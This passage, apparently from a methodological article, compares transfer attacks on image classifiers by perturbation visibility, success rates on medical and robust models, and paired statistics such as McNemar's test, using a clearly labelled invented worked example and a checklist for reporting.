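| MI | 14.6 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 85.7 | 31.4 |
| BIA (generator) | 15.0 | 0.537 | 0.400 | 97.1 | 50.3 |
| RFA | 15.1 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 77.7 | 73.3 |
| CDA (generator) | 15.7 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 99.2 | 82.1 |

Almost every transfer attack is more visible than PGD by these measures, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that better transfer tends to come with worse visual quality. DI is an exception, raising success on DenseNet121 by 19 points over PGD with nearly the same RMSE, SSIM and LPIPS. Only its FID is clearly worse.

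The measures can give very different results for the same attack. RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, has one of the largest RMSEs but the highest SSIM of all the attacks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to smooth perturbations that leave the structure of the image mostly intact.

The strength of the trade-off therefore depends on the measure of visibility. Across the 25 variants, success on the vision transformer correlates with visibility at 0.56 by PSNR, 0.24 by LPIPS and 0.02 by SSIM. Matching attacks on SSIM would allow RFA a much larger perturbation than matching them on L2 norm.

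Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples to judge 3,000 pairs of images, made from ten photographs and 24 attacks. For each pair, the students chose the image of higher quality or called the two similar. They rated the generator attacks lowest, which agrees with most of the measures. Each pair of attacks had only ten comparisons, one per photograph, so the study can detect only large differences. The students compared the images side by side, which is easier than noticing a change in a single image without the original.

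The attacks change images in recognisably different ways, even under the same bound. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to identify the attack from the image, and it was right 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing.

### Medical images at five bounds

A wide range of perturbation sizes doesn't guarantee an informative correlation. Curl and colleagues tested seven attacks on four sets of medical images (tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays) at bounds from 2/255 to 32/255. They used four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, and the surrogate and victim always came from the same family. Each of their 3,500 data points is one combination of dataset, bound, surrogate, victim and attack.

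| Correlation of success rate with | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| PSNR | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| SSIM | −0.17 | 0.05 | −0.11 |

Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success is largely independent of perturbation size and image quality. Size varied more here than in the other studies, so a narrow range of sizes can't explain the weak link. The lack of fine-tuning is a likelier cause, since many of the "successes" may be errors that would also occur on the unchanged images. A table of error rates on those images would settle this.

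The correlations also include cases where the surrogate and the victim were the same network. These make up a quarter of the results for convolutional networks and a third of those for transformers. Their average success was at least 93% at every bound, so larger perturbations could hardly raise it. Success also varied by dataset, with transfer between convolutional networks averaging 52.8% on chest X-rays and 95.4% on skin lesions.

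In this study, SSIM has a correlation of −0.96 with the L2 norm and 0.87 with PSNR, mainly because all three change together as the bound varies sixteenfold. At the single bound that Zhao and colleagues used, the correlation between PSNR and SSIM is about 0.67. Measures that agree across very different bounds can therefore still rank attacks differently under one bound, and most papers compare attacks under one bound.

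### Smaller bounds and shared images

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) guards against overestimating transfer in three ways. Its main test lowers ε to 4/255. A second test keeps ε at 16/255 but counts an attack as successful only if the network predicts a chosen wrong label, which ordinary image damage is unlikely to produce. All tests use 500 images that every network in the comparison classifies correctly.

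The next table gives the average success rate over three victims (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B), with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column shows how often the targeted attack worked on ResNet-50 itself.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 (%) | Untargeted, 4/255 (%) | Targeted, 16/255 (%) | Targeted, on the surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 100.0 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 27.0 |
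| AWT | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 61.8 |
| P2FA | 30.2 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 64.4 |
| FAP | 17.1 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 73.0 |
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 99.4 |

The large drop at 4/255 doesn't by itself show that image damage caused the successes at 16/255, because a perturbation in a useful direction would also lose much of its effect at a quarter of the size. PGD's perturbations had the same bound but fooled the victim models on only 6.2% of images, which counts against the damage explanation. Damage of PGD's kind and size therefore accounts for few of OPS's successes, although OPS may distort images in a more harmful way. Random noise with the same RMSE as each attack would test the effect of damage directly.

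As in Yu and colleagues' study, the order of the attacks changes with the bound. OPS is first and PGD last at both bounds, but BFA falls from second place at 16/255 to fourth at 4/255, and MEF rises from fourth to second. The attacks in second to fourth place differ by at most 2 percentage points at either bound, so with only 500 images, chance could explain the swap.

The targeted results are harder to interpret because each attack took only ten steps, and targeted attacks often need hundreds. AWT reached the chosen label on just 13.6% of images on the surrogate, so its failure on the victims is weak evidence about transfer. The OPS results are more informative because it succeeded on 100% of images on the surrogate but 11.7% on the victims.

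Changing the surrogate had a greater effect than most changes to the attack. At 16/255, PGD computed on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four ordinary victim models on an average of 78.5% of images, more than OPS did with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The comparison doesn't include L2 norms, so part of the gain may come from larger perturbations, as with RFA.

Sharing an architecture didn't help attacks transfer when the models were trained differently. At a perturbation size of 4/255, attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on at most 2.2% of images, and attacks in the other direction succeeded on at most 6.4%.

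One comparison in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* does match attacks on a perceptual measure, LPIPS distance. It concerns purifiers, programs that try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. The researchers' own attack, PGDTransfer, had an LPIPS distance of 0.0258 at ε = 4/255, so they limited a rival attack, DiffBreak, to that distance instead of limiting the change to each pixel value. Averaged over eight purifiers and one undefended classifier, PGDTransfer succeeded on 80.4% of images and DiffBreak on 58.1%. PGDTransfer's lead therefore doesn't come from a larger LPIPS distance, but the L2 norms of the two attacks' perturbations may still differ.

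## A complete comparison worked through with numbers

The example below compares two attacks, A and B, starting with a raw result and ending with a test of the difference between them. All figures for A and B are invented, but A's perturbation sizes resemble those that Chen and colleagues measured for momentum attacks, and B's resemble those they measured for plain PGD.

A researcher runs attacks A and B on one surrogate for ten steps at ε = 16, using 1,000 images that every model in the test classifies correctly. At their published settings, A fools the victim model on 600 images and B on 480. The researcher then stops both attacks at the same surrogate loss. After that, the researcher reruns them with different step sizes to reach four chosen values of RMSE.

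| Comparison (invented figures) | A: RMSE | A: success (%) | B: RMSE | B: success (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ε, published settings | 12 | 60 | 7 | 48 | A by 12 |
| Same surrogate loss | 9 | 49 | 6 | 40 | A by 9 |
| Same size | 4 | 18 | 4 | 24 | B by 6 |
| Same size | 7 | 40 | 7 | 48 | B by 8 |
| Same size | 10 | 53 | 10 | 61 | B by 8 |
| Same size | 12 | 60 | 12 | 66 | B by 6 |

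### What each result supports

The raw result shows that A at its published settings fools this victim more often than B at its own. It doesn't show that A is the stronger attack under ε = 16, because B at RMSE 12 is still within that bound and succeeds on 66% of images. An attacker limited only by ε would fool the victim more often by running B with a longer step than by switching to A. The curves stop at RMSE 12, so they don't show which attack would succeed more often if both used larger perturbations within the bound.

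A's raw lead of 12 points combines a gain from perturbation size with a smaller loss from direction. Enlarging A's perturbations from RMSE 7 to 12 adds 20 points, but A trails B by 8 points when both are at RMSE 7. If the two attacks are matched at RMSE 12 instead, the gain from size is 18 points and the loss from direction is 6.

The fixed-loss result supports the claim that B overfits the surrogate more than A does. At the same surrogate loss, A's perturbations fool the victim more often, but they are also 50% larger. In the linear approximation, this means A's alignment is two-thirds of B's on the surrogate. On the victim it is about four-fifths of B's, since A needs an RMSE of roughly 8.8 to match the 48% success rate that B reaches at 7. The fixed-loss comparison therefore favors A, while the fixed-size comparison favors B.

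The fixed-size results support the claim that B finds better directions for fooling this victim, at least with ten steps and an RMSE between 4 and 12. Judging whether chance could explain B's lead requires comparing the two attacks' results on each image.

### Testing the difference at RMSE 7

The researcher chose RMSE 7 for the test because B reaches that size at its published settings, and made this choice before seeing any results on the victim models. The 1,000 images divide as follows.

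| Invented counts at RMSE 7 | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 290 | 110 | 400 |
| A fails | 190 | 410 | 600 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

On 700 images the attacks have the same outcome, which says nothing about which is better. On the other 300, two equally good attacks would each win about 150. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(190-110)^2}{190+110} = \frac{6400}{300} \approx 21.3$$

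If the attacks were equally good, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 21.3 about four times in a million.

The test has several versions. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The error rate of the version used above exceeded the nominal 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. They consider this version acceptable if such small violations don't matter, and otherwise recommend a variant called mid-p. They advise against the exact conditional test and the continuity correction, which miss too many real differences. With 300 disagreements the choice hardly matters, since the correction only lowers the test statistic from 21.3 to 20.8.

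The test shows that B's lead is unlikely to be chance, but not how large the lead might be. For that the researcher needs a confidence interval. With n images, a difference d between the success rates, and n_A and n_B images on which only A or only B succeeds, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_A+n_B)/n - d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.30-0.0064}{1000}} \approx 0.0171$$

The 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 1.71 points, or about 4.6 to 11.4.

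A reader can't work out this interval from the two success rates alone. With rates of 40% and 48%, it would be 6.3 to 9.7 percentage points if A succeeded only on images where B also did, and 2.2 to 13.8 if the attacks never succeeded on the same image. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) describes this problem in medical studies and shows how to recover the missing counts from a reported p-value. Here, dividing 80² by 21.3 gives about 300 disagreements, which must split into 190 and 110 to differ by 80.

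### Why pairing matters

If the researcher ignored the pairing and treated the results as if each attack had run on its own 1,000 images, the standard error would rise to 2.21 points and the interval would widen to between 3.7 and 12.3 points. Without pairing, the researcher would need about 1,670 images for each attack to get the same precision as the paired comparison.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing for comparisons of language models, where the same questions are often hard for both models. In the example, the outcomes of A and B correlate at 0.40 across images. The same images are probably also hard for different real attacks. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 100 networks. The share of networks fooled had a standard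 deviation of 0.02 among examples made from the same image, but 0.18 among all examples, so transfer depended much more on the image than on the perturbation.

Pairing can change the conclusion when the difference is small. Suppose B had won 170 of the 300 disagreements and A 130, a lead of 4 points. The paired interval would be 0.6 to 7.4 points and the unpaired one −0.3 to 8.3 points, so only the paired analysis would rule out a tie.

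Differences in published tables are often smaller than that. Wang and colleagues give single success rates without intervals in their 2026 benchmark. On VGG-16, an attack called PC-I-FGSM has a success rate of 59.1%, compared with 57.9% for MI, a difference of 12 images out of 1,000. McNemar's statistic would exceed 3.84 only if the two attacks had different outcomes on fewer than 38 images, and the published rates don't show whether they did.

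Using different images for each attack could also skew the comparison. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, found that transfer success could differ by up to 12.5% between random draws of 1,000 images. Most pairs of draws would differ by much less, but the largest difference is greater than the gap between A and B.

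Keeping only the images that every model classifies correctly also means that the test images no longer represent the full dataset. When Ozbulak and colleagues applied this rule to seven networks, only 19,025 ImageNet validation images (38%) remained. Adding one weak network can remove many images, so success rates from papers with different sets of models aren't directly comparable, even if all the papers use this rule.

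### More victims and more seeds

The interval of 4.6 to 11.4 accounts for uncertainty from the choice of images, but not from the choice of victim or surrogate, or from randomness within an attack. DI, for example, resizes images randomly, so it produces different perturbations on each run. Running each attack with several random seeds shows how much this randomness affects its success rate.

Training the surrogate also involves a random seed. Katzir and Elovici trained two surrogates that differed only in their initial weights and tested matching examples from each on 100 victims. The outcomes agreed in 80% of cases, but agreement fell to 27% after they excluded examples that fooled no victim from either surrogate. Their attack stays close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so stronger perturbations may give more consistent outcomes. Still, a lead measured on one trained copy of a surrogate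 could be partly due to that copy's random seed.

The comparison needs more victims because a ranking on one network may not hold on another. Suppose B leads by 12, 10, 9 and 8 points on four convolutional victims and trails by 4 on a vision transformer. B's average lead is 7 points, even though it is the worse choice against the transformer.

Testing 1,000 images on five victims produces 5,000 paired results, but they are not independent, because every victim receives the same perturbations. If B beats A on an image against one network, it will often do so against a similar one. Suppose the differences between A and B vary as much on each victim as they did at RMSE 7, and have a correlation of 0.5 between any two victims. Treating all 5,000 results as independent then gives a standard error of 0.77 points, but the correct value is 1.33 points.

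The simplest remedy is to average over the V victims for each image first:

$$\bar d_i = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}(b_{iv}-a_{iv}), \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(\bar d_i-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

Here a_iv is 1 if A fools victim v on image i and 0 otherwise, b_iv is the same for B, and d̄ is the mean of the d̄_i. The result is nearly identical to Miller's clustered standard error for paired data, with each image as a cluster. In one language-model test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error. Results from different seeds can be averaged in the same way.

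*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) discusses a model that assumes equal covariance between any two results in a cluster. This assumption suits interchangeable questions better than victim models, because two VGG networks resemble each other more than either resembles a transformer. Averaging the results within each image doesn't require this assumption.

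Even a correct clustered interval applies only to the victims in the test. If the five invented leads came from a random sample of all possible victims, the 95% interval for the average lead would be −0.9 to 14.9. But researchers mostly pick well-known networks, many of them closely related, instead of sampling at random, so even that interval may be too narrow. Results for each victim are more informative than a single average.

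### How faults change the numbers

A success rate can be calculated only over examples that fool the surrogate, which is how Katzir and Elovici define transfer. Suppose A at RMSE 7 fools the surrogate on 625 images and the victim on 400, with 375 images fooling both. B fools the surrogate on all 1,000 images and the victim on 480. Counting only examples that fool the surrogate gives A a success rate of 60% and B 48%, although B fools the victim on 80 more images. If one attack's success rate on the surrogate is well below 100%, the comparison may be distorted in this way.

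Dropping images that miss the target loss has a similar effect in the fixed-loss comparison. Suppose A reaches the target on every image but B reaches it on only 800, which include 380 of B's 400 successes. Dropping the other 200 from B's results raises its success rate from 40% to 47.5% and shrinks A's lead from 9 points to 1.5. B had the most trouble with the surrogate on the dropped images, and it would probably have more trouble fooling the victim on them too. Readers can spot the problem if the paper reports how many images it counted for each attack, because the two numbers will differ.

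In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) state their denominator more clearly than most. They count only images that both the surrogate and the victim classify correctly before the attack. For their largest test, they average over four random sets of 10,000 images and report a standard deviation below 1%. Their rule for counting images can still select different images for each victim, a problem avoided by using one common set for all victims.

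An average RMSE can hide a wide spread of sizes. If half of B's perturbations have an RMSE of 4 and half have 10, the average is 7. If the images in both halves are similar, B's success rate would be 42.5%, the average of 24% at RMSE 4 and 61% at RMSE 10, instead of 48%. Its lead over A, whose perturbations all have an RMSE of 7, would fall from 8 points to 2.5. A spread can instead raise the success rate if an attack gives its larger perturbations to the harder images. Percentiles of the RMSE would show the spread, but not which images received the larger perturbations, so the researcher should check that separately.

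A researcher who chooses the perturbation size after seeing the curves can pick one that favours their preferred attack. Here B leads at all four sizes, so the choice affects only the margin. But if two attacks were equally good, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference 18.5% of the time. Tests on the same images are correlated, which lowers that figure but doesn't remove the problem. To test all four sizes, a researcher can divide the 5% threshold by four. The result at RMSE 7 easily passes this stricter test.

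Two attacks can't differ much on a victim where both have success rates near 0% or near 100%. If B leads by 8 points on one victim and both attacks fail completely on four others, B's average lead across the five is 1.6 points. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, OPS and AWT were computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255. They fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 2.2% and 2.0% of 500 images, a difference of one image. On an ordinary ConvNeXt-B, the same two attacks differed by 7.4 points.

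The paper also divides the transfer success rate by the success rate of the same attack run directly on the victim. This helps when comparing victims that differ in robustness, but it can mislead when comparing attacks. With an adversarially trained Swin-B as the surrogate, PGD fooled an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B on 2.2% of images and OPS on 1.6%. PGD succeeded on 14.2% of images when run directly on that ConvNeXt-B, and OPS on 4.4%. The normalised rates are 15% for PGD and 36% for OPS, so OPS looks more than twice as good even though it fooled the victim on fewer images.

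### What to report

Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because an attacker would usually have to submit such a file. PNG is safer than JPEG, since JPEG compression alters pixel values and can push some changes past ε. Perturbation size and surrogate loss should be measured on the saved images.

A paper that compares transfer attacks should give the following for each attack:

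- **Bound:** the norm, ε and the pixel scale.
- **Realised size:** the average L2 norm and RMSE, their 10th and 90th percentiles, and the image resolution.
- **Surrogate loss:** its definition, its average and percentiles when the attack stops, and the share of images that reached any target level.
- **Steps:** their number, the step size, and the gradient computations per step.
- **Tuning budget:** how many settings the researchers tried, and on which images and models.
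- **Denominator:** the number of images, the rule for choosing them, and any exclusions.
- **Curves:** success against perturbation size for each victim.
- **Paired result:** the number of images on which both attacks, only A, only B and neither succeeded, with the difference and its 95% interval.
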